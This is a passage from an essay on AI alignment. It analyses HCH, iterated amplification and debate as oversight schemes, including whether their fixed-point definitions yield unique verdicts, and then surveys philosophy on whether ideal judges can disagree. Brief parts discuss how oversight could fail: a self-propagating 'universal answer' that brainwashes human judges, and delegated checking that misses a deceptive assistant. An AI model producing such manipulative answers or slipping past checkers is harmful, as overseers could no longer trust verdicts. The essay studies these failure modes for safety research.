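In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth describes HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the time each copy has to think. Giving Hugh a minute per question and giving him a day are different procedures and may produce different verdicts. A copy of a tired Hugh may also split a question differently from a copy of a rested one.

The definition must also specify which messages are permitted, because this affects which questions HCH can answer. In weak HCH, the copies exchange ordinary text, short enough for Hugh to read in the time he has. In strong HCH, a message may contain pointers to stored text of any length, so Hugh can give a copy more text than he could read himself. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* and a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Evan Hubinger assumes that Hugh is an exact judge who works in polynomial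 time. He shows that weak HCH can then answer every yes-or-no question that a program can settle in exponential time, and strong HCH can answer every one that a program can settle at all.

The last setting is depth, which people generally take to be infinite for HCH (Harth, 2020, *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*). The commenter cousin_it asked Christiano about a finite version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for a day and sends ten queries to the next level. This tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thinking. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, but said that most people are less optimistic. One doubter was cousin_it, who pointed out that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus.

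### When every sub-question is smaller

Write $M(q)$ for the machine's answer to a question $q$, and $H(q,M)$ for Hugh's answer to $q$ when he can consult the machine $M$. HCH is then a machine for which

$$M(q) = H(q, M)\quad\text{for every question } q.$$

A solution is any machine that satisfies this equation. It is a fixed point of amplification, meaning that training it on the answers Hugh gives with its help would not change its answers.

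Two assumptions guarantee exactly one solution. The first is that every question has a size, which is a non-negative whole number, and Hugh asks the machine only questions smaller than the one he is answering. The second is that Hugh is deterministic, so the same question and the same replies always lead him to the same next query and the same final answer.

The equation can't have two solutions. Suppose that $M$ and $M'$ both satisfy it. Hugh answers questions of size 0 without help, because no question is smaller, so $M$ and $M'$ agree on these. Now suppose they agree on every question smaller than $n$, and take a question of size $n$. Hugh's first query depends only on the question, so it's the same with either machine. Since the query is smaller than $n$, both machines give the same reply. His second query depends only on the question and that reply, so it's the same too, and so on until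 he gives his answer. The two machines therefore agree on questions of size $n$ and, by induction, on all questions. A solution does exist, because we can work out the answers to questions of size 0, use them to work out the answers to questions of size 1, and continue upwards.

One task in Christiano and colleagues' experiment can work this way. $X$ receives a shuffle of 64 items and must find where an item ends up after the shuffle is applied up to 64 times. To find where item 5 goes after 64 shuffles, Hugh can ask where it goes after 32. If the answer is position 20, he asks where an item in position 20 goes after another 32. The number of shuffles halves at each level, so after six levels one shuffle is left, which Hugh can look up.

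A question can be smaller than the one before it without being shorter. In Hubinger's first proof, Hugh simulates a computer program. He receives a full description of the program's current state, works out one step, and sends the new state to the machine as the next question. The new question is smaller because the program has one step fewer left to run, and Hubinger's induction is on the number of steps left. In the follow-up, Hugh answers questions such as which symbol is at a certain place in memory at step 1,000, and asks only about step 999. He writes the step number in digits, so a short question can refer to a step far beyond any he could count to. Hugh can therefore settle problems that take exponential time while reading only short messages.

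Richard Kennaway, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested that Hugh should only ask questions smaller than the one he was answering. But he doubted that this would gain much, since Hugh would get the same answer he would have reached alone, only faster. With the ten-level tree, though, reaching that answer alone would take Hugh three million years.

### When questions loop

Suppose Hugh receives a yes-or-no question and puts the same question to the machine. If he repeats the reply, the equation becomes $M(q)=M(q)$, so "yes" and "no" are both solutions. If he always gives the opposite of the reply, the machine's answer would have to be the opposite of itself, so there is no deterministic solution.

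A sensible Hugh wouldn't do either of these on purpose, but he could end up in a loop by accident. Suppose he concludes that Eve should go to Bali if her friend Frank is going, and asks the machine whether Frank is going. The next copy of Hugh knows that Frank will go if Eve does, and asks whether Eve is going. The copy after that asks about Frank again. The answers are consistent if both friends go, and also if neither does.

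The questions can also go on forever without repeating. If Hugh simulates a program that never stops, each question describes a new state, and each copy passes up whatever answer it gets from the next. The machine could answer "accept" to every question in the chain or "reject" to every one. Hubinger's proof for strong HCH accordingly covers only programs that halt. His standard of success also requires every optimal model to answer correctly, so one optimal model that answers incorrectly would invalidate the guarantee.

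In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it raised a more alarming version of this problem. HCH is a fixed point of a process that probably has many fixed points, and some of them might be strange. One could return a "universal answer" that brainwashes the human who reads it into returning the same answer. In another, the human could be irrationally convinced of something, such as that God exists but nobody can communicate the proof. Since developers will only approximate HCH, cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

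Christiano agreed. He replied that if the queries aren't well-founded, HCH isn't uniquely defined even once you specify the human, and there is a whole class of solutions. He thought excluding a bad solution would take work, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself.

The universal answer is a text $u$ that makes Hugh return $u$ whenever he reads it. If he consults the machine at least once on every question, a machine that always returns $u$ is a solution. It is no longer a solution if every chain of questions ends, because the copies at the bottom answer without reading anything from the machine. But a copy might still write $u$ unprompted. The bottom row of the ten-level tree has a billion copies, so if one question in a hundred million leads a copy to do this, about ten copies will, and $u$ will spread to the top, making the tree's single verdict worthless.

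### Answers with probabilities

The case that had no solution gets one if the machine can answer at random. Let $p$ be the probability that the machine says yes, and let $f(p)$ be the probability that Hugh then says yes. A solution is a value of $p$ for which $f(p)=p$. If Hugh reverses every reply, then $f(p)=1-p$, so the solution is $p=0.5$. If $f$ is continuous, at least one solution exists, because $f(p)-p$ is at least 0 at $p=0$ and at most 0 at $p=1$, so it must equal 0 for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

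Similar theorems cover many questions at once. *Bounded Oracle Induction* explains that reflective oracles rely on one of them, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle, so it closely resembles HCH. Kakutani's theorem shows that a solution exists, but not that there is only one. When a program gets stuck in an infinite loop, the oracle in *Single bit reflective oracles are enough* behaves as if the missing output followed some arbitrary but fixed probability distribution, so a question about that output has an answer only because someone chose one.

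Some loops do have a single solution. Suppose Hugh says yes 80% of the time when the machine says yes, and 30% of the time when it says no. Then

$$f(p) = 0.8p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.5p,$$

and the only solution of $p = 0.3 + 0.5p$ is 0.6. If the machine starts at 0 and we repeatedly replace it with Hugh's own answers, the chance of a yes goes 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on. If it starts at 1, the sequence is 1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65. Each step halves the distance to 0.6.

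The general condition is that $f$ must be a contraction, which means that for some constant $c$ below 1,

$$|f(p)-f(p')| \le c\,|p-p'|\quad\text{for all } p \text{ and } p'.$$

Two solutions $p$ and $p'$ would satisfy $|p-p'| = |f(p)-f(p')| \le c\,|p-p'|$, which is possible with $c < 1$ only if they are equal. In the example, $c$ is 0.5. With many questions, if the distance between two machines is the largest gap between their chances of a yes on any question, the condition $c < 1$ easily fails. If Hugh uses ten replies, and each can shift his chance of a yes by 0.2, an error of the same size in all ten can produce an error twice that size in his chance of a yes.

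Hugh also can't trust the machine completely under a contraction, because if he always copies its reply, $c$ is 1. He can trust it completely when questions get smaller at every step, because then there are no loops. A contraction allows loops, but only if Hugh always keeps some independence from the machine.

If Hugh consults the machine once on the question he received, there can be more than one solution only if he always repeats its reply. Multiple solutions arise more easily if he consults it several times. Suppose he asks three independent copies the same question and goes with the majority. Then $f(p)=3p^2-2p^3$, an S-shaped curve with a slope of 1.5 in the middle, and the solutions are 0, 0.5 and 1. If he ignores the copies one time in ten and tosses a coin instead, there are still three solutions, at about 0.06, 0.5 and 0.94. A machine that starts slightly above 0.5 moves towards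 0.94, and one that starts slightly below moves towards 0.06. If he tosses the coin more than a third of the time, the slope stays below 1 and the only solution is 0.5, which makes the machine's answer no better than a coin toss.

A related trade-off appears in small neural networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly applying the same step to their own state. They are only an analogy for HCH, but researchers can observe their fixed points. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that one such network, the hierarchical reasoning model, has several fixed points, some of them false solutions. The model stays at the first one it reaches, usually the one closest to where it started.

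*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) started another network from eight different states on each of 32 Sudoku puzzles, and varied how strongly each step fed the puzzle back in. At the strength used in training, 0.47, the network reached a stable fixed point on 91% of the puzzles. At 0.1 it didn't converge. Above 0.7 it converged within a few steps to a single fixed point, which no longer solved the puzzle.

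Training can also fail to converge. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences, train an AI system to score well on it, collect preferences about the new outputs and fit the reward model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls a reward model stable if this retraining leaves it unchanged. It cites three conditions under which the process converges steadily to a unique stable model, but warns that convergence isn't guaranteed.

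Even if HCH has a unique solution, a trained model may not reach it. Harth points out that an infinite HCH could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, which no trained model can do. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* concluded that arguments about the exact solution don't establish that a trained system is safe. Another commenter replied that it's still useful to know what would happen at the optimum.

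### Depth limits, budgets and histories

The simplest way to stop loops is a depth limit. Let $M_0$ be Hugh alone, and let $M_n$ be Hugh with access to $M_{n-1}$. The number of levels left now serves as the size of a question, so the earlier proof gives exactly one verdict for each depth if Hugh is deterministic, or one probability if he answers at random. But the verdict may still change as the limit grows.

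| How Hugh answers | Solutions without a limit | Verdict as the depth limit grows |
|---|---|---|
| Asks only smaller questions | One | Settles once the limit covers the longest chain |
| Repeats the reply | "Yes" and "no" | Stays at whatever the bottom copy says |
| Reverses the reply | None, or 0.5 with chance | Alternates between "yes" and "no" |
| Says yes with chance $0.3+0.5p$ | 0.6 | Approaches 0.6 whatever the bottom copy says |
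| Follows the majority of three copies | 0, 0.5 and 1 | Approaches 0 or 1, unless the bottom copy is at exactly 0.5 |

If Hugh repeats the reply, and one developer tells the bottom copy to say "yes" when unsure while another tells it to say "no", the two developers could get opposite verdicts at every depth. Kennaway asked how the bottom copy differs from the others and whether it knows it's at the bottom. It has to find out somehow, because it has no machine to consult. A depth limit therefore adds to the original definition, and this addition can decide the verdict.

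If messages have a maximum length and Hugh is deterministic, there are only finitely many possible machines. Each one depends only on the one before, so as the depth limit grows, the verdict must either settle or cycle forever. This doesn't follow if Hugh can see how many levels are left, because he might then answer differently at each depth. An answer that has stayed the same for a while may still change. *Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026), a study of recurrent networks, measures the step after which an answer never changes again, but only in retrospect and up to a fixed number of steps. It also warns that a network can settle on a wrong answer.

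A budget is more flexible than a depth limit. Each question comes with a budget of further queries, and Hugh divides what is left of it among his sub-questions. He could use most of Eve's budget on her passport and very little on beaches. The budget shrinks at every step, so each starting budget again gives one verdict, as long as Hugh can't increase it. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a program that exponentially increases its own time limit with each call to the oracle, until it can simulate any program. A limit on the whole chain of calls prevents this.

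Hugh can also pass on a question's history. Vaniver, another commenter on Christiano's post, suggested sending each copy a count of how often the question has been divided, or the whole chain of questions that led to it. A copy asked whether Eve is going could then see that the chain began with that question, and reply that it can't make progress. If copies always stop at a repeated question, and questions have a maximum length, every chain ends. But a copy may not recognize a repeated question if it is worded differently, and may not have time to read a long history. Vaniver also noted that copies in different branches of the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times. With histories attached, those copies no longer receive exactly the same question, so their answers may not match.

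### Strong and weak factored cognition

A single verdict is useful only if splitting questions leads to good answers. The factored cognition hypothesis claims that it does. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Rohin Shah distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one.

- The strong version holds that, for any question, a person can either answer it correctly or split it into sub-questions and combine the sub-answers into the right answer.
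- The weak version holds that, for any question with a correct answer, some tree of sub-questions supports that answer in a way a person can check. The person can verify the answers at the ends of the tree, and can verify every other answer on the assumption that the sub-answers below it are correct. The person also never accepts a wrong answer when the sub-answers are right.

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime. Hugh can easily check that 83 times 97 is 8,051, but he may not know how to find those factors. The weak version only requires Hugh to check the factors, whereas the strong version also requires him to find a way to split the question.

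Amplification needs the strong version because Hugh has to do the splitting and combining himself. Debate needs only the weak version because an honest debater supplies the sub-questions and their answers, and the judge only has to check them. But debate needs debaters powerful enough to find the whole tree. One motivation Harth gives for debate is that a good decomposition may exist that the human can't find.

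The two versions may be equivalent if computing power is unlimited, since Hugh could then search through all possible trees. Shah notes that this depends on how one thinks about computational budgets. For 8,051, Hugh could ask copies to try every number from 2 to 89, since any number this size that isn't prime has a factor in that range. For a 300-digit number, the same search would cover about $10^{150}$ candidates, which an infinite HCH could complete but no version with a realistic budget could.

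The strong version isn't enough to make HCH correct either. Read literally, it's true of a Hugh who passes every question on unchanged, since he gives the right answer whenever the reply he gets is right. Strong factored cognition means the machine with all the correct answers is a solution, but there may be others. If every chain of questions also ends, that machine is the only solution, and HCH is correct. A Hugh who always splits questions into smaller ones, but does it badly, has a single verdict that may be wrong.

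Demski is unsure whether HCH is a gold standard. He also objected, in response to Shah, that even the weak version looks like a very strong claim, since it requires every question with a correct answer to have a tree that a person can check. Google DeepMind describes amplified oversight as reducing questions that are too hard to supervise to ones it assumes people can supervise.

The evidence so far suggests that this depends on the task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) discusses a study in which delegating sub-tasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The sub-questions revealed what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A copy of Hugh who sees only one part of a conversation could easily make the same mistake, since the suspicious pattern may not appear in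 any single part. Which tasks people can usefully split is still unknown.

People also make mistakes when they check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person reviewing a single model's answer in rounds. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly, and both rates must be supplied for each application. Shah's two hypotheses include no such error rates, so they describe a more reliable person than the protocol does.

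More levels of checking don't necessarily help. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge in a stack sees only the text passed up by the judge below, later judges have no more information than earlier ones about whether an answer is true. The proof doesn't cover systems that also pass up other evidence, such as a record of what the model looked up. HCH can do better than a single stack when its copies look at different parts of a long document, as Christiano and colleagues propose. But extra copies don't help with something none of them can see, such as the hidden coin.

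## The view that equally ideal judges can disagree

Some argue that two ideal judges can know the same facts, make no errors and still answer differently. They draw on older philosophical disputes about truth, value and evidence. Their view matters here because debate and amplification give, at best, one verdict for each judge. Replacing Hugh with someone else, for example, turns HCH into a different system with its own answers. The choice of judge would hardly matter if ideal judges always agreed, which is natural to expect because an ideal judge seems to have nothing left to get wrong.

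### Truth and ideal conditions

If truth is simply what an ideal judge would accept, ideal judges can't disagree about what is true. Hilary Putnam proposed a version of this view in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), on which a statement is true if accepting it would be justified under ideal conditions for inquiry. Nobody can reach such conditions, just as nobody can build the frictionless planes that physicists reason about. A true statement may lack a justification today, but one must be possible. Putnam also expected truth to be stable, or "convergent".

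Putnam was arguing against metaphysical realism. According to his earlier essay *Realism and Reason*, the most important consequence of metaphysical realism is that truth has no necessary connection with evidence. On that view, we might all be brains in vats, and a theory that passes every test we have might still be false.

Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, compares Putnam's proposal with one by the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce identified truth with the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed by all who investigate", and seems to have believed that inquiry really would reach it. Philosophers now usually attribute a more cautious claim to him, which Wright puts roughly like this:

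$$P \text{ is true} \iff \text{anyone who appraised } P \text{ under conditions } U \text{ would believe } P.$$

Here $U$ is a single state of complete information, the same for every statement $P$.

Putnam later insisted that he had never meant this, because he didn't think any one situation could be ideal for answering every question. The ideal situation for finding out whether there is a chair in his study is standing in the study in good light, with good eyesight and a clear head, but that would be little help in counting the primes below 16. Wright therefore offers a second formula, which replaces $U$ with conditions $C_P$ that are good enough for judging the particular statement $P$.

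Putnam also had a logical reason for rejecting $U$. Suppose that investigators at the end of inquiry establish that nobody will ever settle whether Eve saw a whale on her tenth birthday. Then they can't settle it either, so even they can't know everything. Wright finds this unconvincing, because it assumes that the statement about the whale is true or false even if nobody could settle it. Someone who ties truth to what people could find out has no right to assume this.

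### More than one ideal condition

The second formula leaves open whether only one set of conditions is good enough. Suppose that $C_1$ and $C_2$ both are. Write $T$ for "$P$ is true", and $B_1$ and $B_2$ for the claims that judges under $C_1$ and $C_2$ would believe $P$. Applying the formula to each gives

$$T \iff B_1 \quad\text{and}\quad T \iff B_2, \quad\text{so}\quad B_1 \iff B_2.$$

The two judges therefore agree, but this is no evidence that real idealised judges would, since agreement is an assumption of the formula. If they disagreed, a defender of the formula could say that one set of conditions wasn't good enough, or admit that $P$ is true only relative to a judge.

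Putnam accepted some relativity of this kind. He rejected the idea that the world has exactly one true description, and gave the example of a world with three particles. One person says there are three objects. Another counts every combination of particles as an object too, and says there are seven. Putnam thought both could be right, because nothing in the world fixes what counts as an object. Two judges who counted in these different ways would return different verdicts on "How many objects are there?", although they would agree about every particle.

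Putnam eventually preferred to speak only of better and worse conditions for judging each statement. If conditions can always improve, a judge's opinion may settle as they do, and truth can be the opinion it settles on. But a judge might also accept $P$ after a year of inquiry, reject it after ten and accept it again after a hundred. Better conditions also don't always form a single scale. Someone who has lived in Bali knows what it's like, while someone who has never left home can assess it without nostalgia. More time could improve both judges without making either a better version of the other.

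Wright found a further problem with both formulas. Let $P$ be the statement that ideal conditions will never obtain, which is presumably true. A judge under ideal conditions wouldn't believe $P$, because the conditions would then obtain, so the formula wrongly makes $P$ false. Wright repairs this by comparing truth and belief within the imagined situation:

$$\text{if someone appraised } P \text{ under } C_P, \text{ then } (P \text{ would be true} \iff \text{they would believe } P).$$

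In this version, two judges whose conditions are both good enough must agree about $P$ if judging $P$ makes no difference to whether it is true, because their beliefs must match the same fact. If judging $P$ does make a difference, they can disagree and both be right. For example, a judge who examines Eve's ticket and diary may correctly accept the statement "Eve has told nobody about her trip". A judge who asks Eve correctly rejects it, because she tells that judge about the trip.

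Wright also requires that people can specify the good conditions by building on ordinary ideas, such as good light and a clear head. If "good enough" only means whatever it takes to be right, then even a metaphysical realist can accept the formula. Likewise, if we define ideal judges as judges who are always right, they will agree on every question that has one right answer, but the definition won't help anyone choose or improve a judge.

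### Why idealise values at all?

The corresponding view about value is idealising subjectivism, which holds that what is good for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would want. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) explains why a subjectivist shouldn't just use people's actual attitudes. If disapproving of something made it wrong for you, you could never be mistaken about right and wrong, and reflection would be pointless.

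Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asked what entitles a subjectivist to idealise. People repair a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If its reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and repairs would be pointless. Similarly, anyone who improves a person's information to get better answers about value seems to assume that the right answers were there already. Enoch concludes that most subjectivists idealise only because their theory would otherwise give implausible answers.

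Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that idealisation does aim at an existing fact, which is what an option would really be like, and not a fact about value. Suppose researchers want to know which ice cream someone likes best. They can clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure the taster is equally hungry each time. This gives the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour without anyone having to assume that one flavour is the right one to prefer. Similarly, a person who wants to marry their high school sweetheart, without knowing that the two are incompatible, wants the marriage they imagine and not the one they would have. Sobel therefore thinks subjectivists have a good reason to give more authority to informed desires. Enoch responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

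I think Sobel's reply defends idealisation well, but it gives no reason to expect agreement. Two tasters can complete the same test perfectly and still have different favourites. It may also be impossible to give one judge an accurate impression of everything. Sobel had earlier pointed out that someone who has had many first kisses can no longer learn what one would be like for a person who had never been kissed. An ideal judge who learns about the options in one order may therefore lack an experience that another ideal judge has.

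### Carlsmith's argument from divergence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that idealising subjectivism may not pick out a single set of values even for one person. He imagines a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a particular place in its code. We can find out what the robot values by reading that line, and we can make the robot more intelligent without changing it. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such line. Their desires, habits and principles often conflict, and idealisation has to make them coherent. We therefore can't choose an idealisation procedure by checking that it leaves a person's values unchanged, since their values are whatever the procedure produces.

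Different idealisation procedures may produce different values. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal self have read it? The altruist might call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Carlsmith also imagines a "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate machines whose value the present Joe can't understand, while the present Joe would prefer happy puppies. If the only values are those that idealisation produces, it's hard to say whether galaxy Joe has discovered something or gone wrong.

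Subjectivists usually hold that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want, so the facts may not favour one procedure over another. Full information looks like a neutral choice because a person who has it can learn nothing more from the world, but that person still has to decide how far to trust general principles when they conflict with particular intuitions. The order in which people learn things may also affect the views they end up with, even if they all learn everything eventually.

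A person could instead choose a procedure based on their present attitudes. These may also conflict, and the choice might depend on the weather or the last book they read. Even if they clearly preferred one procedure, we would still have to explain why that preference should override their opinions about everything else. The preference could also be mistaken. If people learn that their favourite procedure would make them give up something they cherish, they can reasonably count that against the procedure.

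The remaining option is to choose the procedure that an idealised self would choose. But we need a procedure to identify that self, so this is circular. Write $c(p)$ for the procedure a person would choose after going through procedure $p$. We could require

$$c(p) = p,$$

so that the person still endorses the procedure afterwards. Like the equation for HCH, this one can have many solutions. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips will probably endorse the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips.

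Adding checks doesn't clearly help. We could have ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and let them take a step only if ten more copies approved it after another thousand years. But it's unclear why we should stop there rather than use a hundred copies or a billion years. In practice, limited resources would force us to stop somewhere, but that doesn't explain why the result should define what is valuable.

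Carlsmith accepts that reasonable procedures might all converge. Even if they don't, they may agree on a good deal. For example, he doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks. His argument shows only that the claim of convergence needs evidence, and it depends on assuming that no values exist independently of the procedure. He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing.

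HCH is an idealisation procedure, so its designers face the same problem when they choose its settings. Hugh may have no settled opinion about which settings to use, and the designers can't ask HCH without first choosing its settings.

### Too many ideal selves

An article in *Synthese* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion with the example of Greenie, who wants good health, close relationships and an interesting life, and cares strongly about the environment. Information rules out some options for her. For example, she won't drink a glass of petrol that she mistook for gin once she learns what it is. But information also adds options, because she would love some things she has never tried. A fully informed Greenie might do equally well as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology investor, or even as an eco-terrorist, unless some value independent of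 her desires rules that out.

A single ideal Greenie might appreciate all these lives and rate them as equal, which would give the real Greenie no way to choose. Or perhaps nobody could fully appreciate both the biologist's life and the terrorist's, in which case there are several ideal Greenies, who may find one another's values repulsive.

The article considers some ways to break the tie. Coherence can't break it, because every ideal self is already coherent. Another suggestion is to favour the ideal self most like the real person. But similarity could mean keeping the largest number of present values, the strongest ones or those held longest, and these might favour different selves. It's also unclear why similarity to the real self should matter so much, when we idealise because the real self makes mistakes.

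The ideal selves could also vote, but the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose Eve has nine ideal selves, who rank three destinations as follows.

| Number of ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Bali | Alaska | Ohio |
| 3 | Alaska | Ohio | Bali |
| 2 | Ohio | Alaska | Bali |

If each ideal self votes only for its first choice, Bali wins with four votes. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice earns one, Alaska wins with 12 points, against eight for Bali and seven for Ohio. Bali would also lose a direct vote against either of the others by five to four. According to the article, voting probably wouldn't fit well with subjectivism, even if someone found a rule that always gave a result. It proposes that the real person is free to choose which ideal self to follow. Two people with the same desires could then make different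 choices without either being mistaken.

### Permissivism and uniqueness

Even judges who leave values aside may disagree about what the same evidence supports. What Richard Feldman called the Uniqueness Thesis implies that they can't all be rational if they do. It holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any proposition, such as believing it, disbelieving it or suspending judgment. Permissivism is the view that evidence sometimes justifies more than one.

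Thomas Kelly pointed out that the uniqueness thesis can mean either that a given person with given evidence has only one rational attitude available, or that any two people with that evidence must have the same one. A permissivist could hold that each judge's standards fix one rational answer for that judge, but that different judges can have different standards, so two judges could still disagree. *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness* defends the thesis only for ideal rationality, which is the version that matters for ideal judges. Ordinary people with the same evidence may disagree and still both be fairly rational.

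The best-known argument for uniqueness is in White's (2005) *Epistemic permissiveness*. Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. The juror could then swallow a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, and end up with a belief that the evidence allows. If weighing the evidence can equally well lead to either belief, it's hard to see why the juror should bother weighing it. But a belief picked at random by a pill is a poor guide to whether the defendant is guilty.

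Titelbaum and Kopec have a good reply to this in their "reasoning room" example. Ten people share the same evidence but reason about it differently. On each question, nine reach the right answer and one reaches the wrong answer, and nobody can predict who will be wrong. Each person is therefore right 90% of the time, so following their own reasoning is much better than taking a pill that gives them the right answer half the time. The person who gets a question wrong seems to have been just as rational as the others. Titelbaum and Kopec conclude that there are several perfectly rational methods of reasoning that sometimes give different answers.

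Miriam Schoenfield answers White in a similar way. She argues that someone who thinks their own standards tend to lead to the truth won't consider a belief picked at random just as good, even if they accept that other people's standards are rational too. She suggests that some bodies of evidence may permit both belief and disbelief in God. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* also concludes that White's arguments fail against the view that the same evidence can make it rational to believe either a claim or its negation.

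The reasoning room example only works if nobody knows the others' answers. Once the ten people compare notes, the one who disagrees has a strong reason to switch. So the example shows that isolated judges can rationally disagree on the same evidence, but not that they can continue to disagree after talking. This matters for debate because a developer normally uses one judge, who can't learn what nine others would have said.

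Greco and Hedden (2016), in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, defend uniqueness by asking why we call opinions rational. They argue that we do so partly to decide whose opinions to adopt. If Eve knows that a rational friend has seen all the evidence about her passport, she can adopt the friend's opinion without examining the evidence herself. But if the evidence permits two opposite opinions, Eve can't decide whether to adopt her friend's opinion just from knowing that it is rational. They also argue that judgments of rationality help people plan what to believe in situations they may face, and that permissivism conflicts with both roles.

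Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, raises a problem for permissivism. Suppose the evidence permits any probability from 0.6 to 0.8, but Eve isn't sure exactly where that range ends. She can be more confident that 0.7 is rational than that 0.8 is, so it seems irrational for her to choose 0.8, even though permissivism implies that 0.8 is rational. This counts against an ideal judge picking any number near the edge of a range, but it has less force against permissivists who think that each judge's own standards permit only one number.

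*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* explains that permissivists need only one permissive case to refute uniqueness, whereas defenders of uniqueness must rule out every such case. Kelly offers a plausible candidate. People want to believe truths and avoid believing falsehoods, and these aims conflict. On the same evidence, a bold person may believe a claim while a cautious person suspends judgment, and neither has obviously misread the evidence.

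*Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* argues that valuing truth can make uniqueness harder to defend, even though its defenders may appeal to the importance of truth. Self-fulfilling beliefs show why this might be so. Suppose Eve will enjoy Bali if and only if she believes she will. She'll be right whether she believes she will enjoy it or believes she won't. If she suspends judgment, she gives up a true belief she could easily have had.

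Permissive cases may also arise when the evidence doesn't determine which theory is true. In Newton's mechanics, no observation could distinguish a solar system at rest in absolute space from one moving through it at a constant velocity. Most people would drop absolute rest because the theory is simpler without it, but this relies on a preference for simple theories rather than on observation. Two judges might give different weights to simplicity and to keeping existing beliefs. A defender of uniqueness can reply that only one weighting is correct, or that rational judges should suspend judgment, although a debate judge who must name a winner can't do that.

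### Two judges and two oracles

A small calculation shows how two error-free judges can give different answers. Carol and Dan must decide whether Eve's passport will arrive in time. Both learn about a clerk's assurance, and both correctly think that it is three times as likely if the passport will arrive in time as if it won't. Bayes' rule tells them to update their odds like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times 3.$$

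Carol starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Her new odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, so she answers yes. Dan starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. His new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%, so he answers no. As judgment oracles, Carol and Dan are functions that return 1 and 0, respectively, for this question.

Further evidence may remove the difference. After a second, independent assurance of the same strength, Dan's odds are 9 to 4, or about 69%, and both judges answer yes. This happens because Dan didn't start at zero and the judges agree about how strong the evidence is. If Dan thought instead that clerks are three times as likely to give an assurance when a delay is coming, the two assurances would lower his probability to about 3% and raise Carol's to 90%. Theorems about agreement between rational people usually assume that everyone starts with the same prior.

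Judges can also give different verdicts when they reach the same probability. Suppose Carol and Dan both think there's an 80% chance that a passport will arrive. Carol will say that it "will arrive" if this is more likely than not, but Dan won't say so unless the chance is at least 90%. If they must answer yes or no, Carol will say yes and Dan will say no. A developer could reduce this difference by asking for a probability or stating the threshold, but neither would give Carol and Dan the same prior.

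These differences also affect amplification because they can change the answers to sub-questions, but they need not change the answer to the main question. If Eve can travel with either a passport or an identity card, and both judges agree that her card is valid, they will both say she can travel, even if they disagree about her passport.

### Four kinds of question

Ideal judges can disagree even about a question whose answer doesn't depend on the judge, unless they are guaranteed to reach that answer. Whether they are guaranteed to reach it depends on the kind of question.

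| Kind of question | Is there an answer independent of the judge? | Must ideal judges agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Yes, if the accepted axioms settle it | Yes, if they can check a proof |
| Empirical | Usually | Only if they can get enough evidence |
| Vague | In clear cases, but borderline cases are disputed | In clear cases |
| Evaluative | Disputed | Only where their values lead to the same choice |

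The case for agreement is strongest for mathematical questions. Any judge who multiplies 83 by 97 will agree that 8,051 isn't prime, whatever their priors. The judge who read "or" as "one or the other but not both" had misunderstood the notation, and a definition would have removed the disagreement. But before anyone has found a proof, judges with limited time may reasonably assign different probabilities to the same conjecture.

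The usual axioms of mathematics also leave some questions unsettled. The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither refute nor prove it. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about whether it has a truth value. Two judges who add different axioms could reach opposite verdicts without any mistake in their proofs.

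Empirical questions usually concern a fact that makes at most one of two conflicting answers right, but judges may be unable to establish that fact. Lizzie Borden either killed her parents with an axe in 1892 or did not. As Wright notes, an eyewitness, or Lizzie herself, may have been in the best position to judge this. Debaters today can offer only the surviving record. If permissivism is right, Carol may rationally think Borden guilty on that record while Dan thinks her innocent, although one of them must be wrong. Judges who have "all the facts" will therefore agree if those facts include what an eyewitness saw, but if they include only the record, the judges' priors may still matter.

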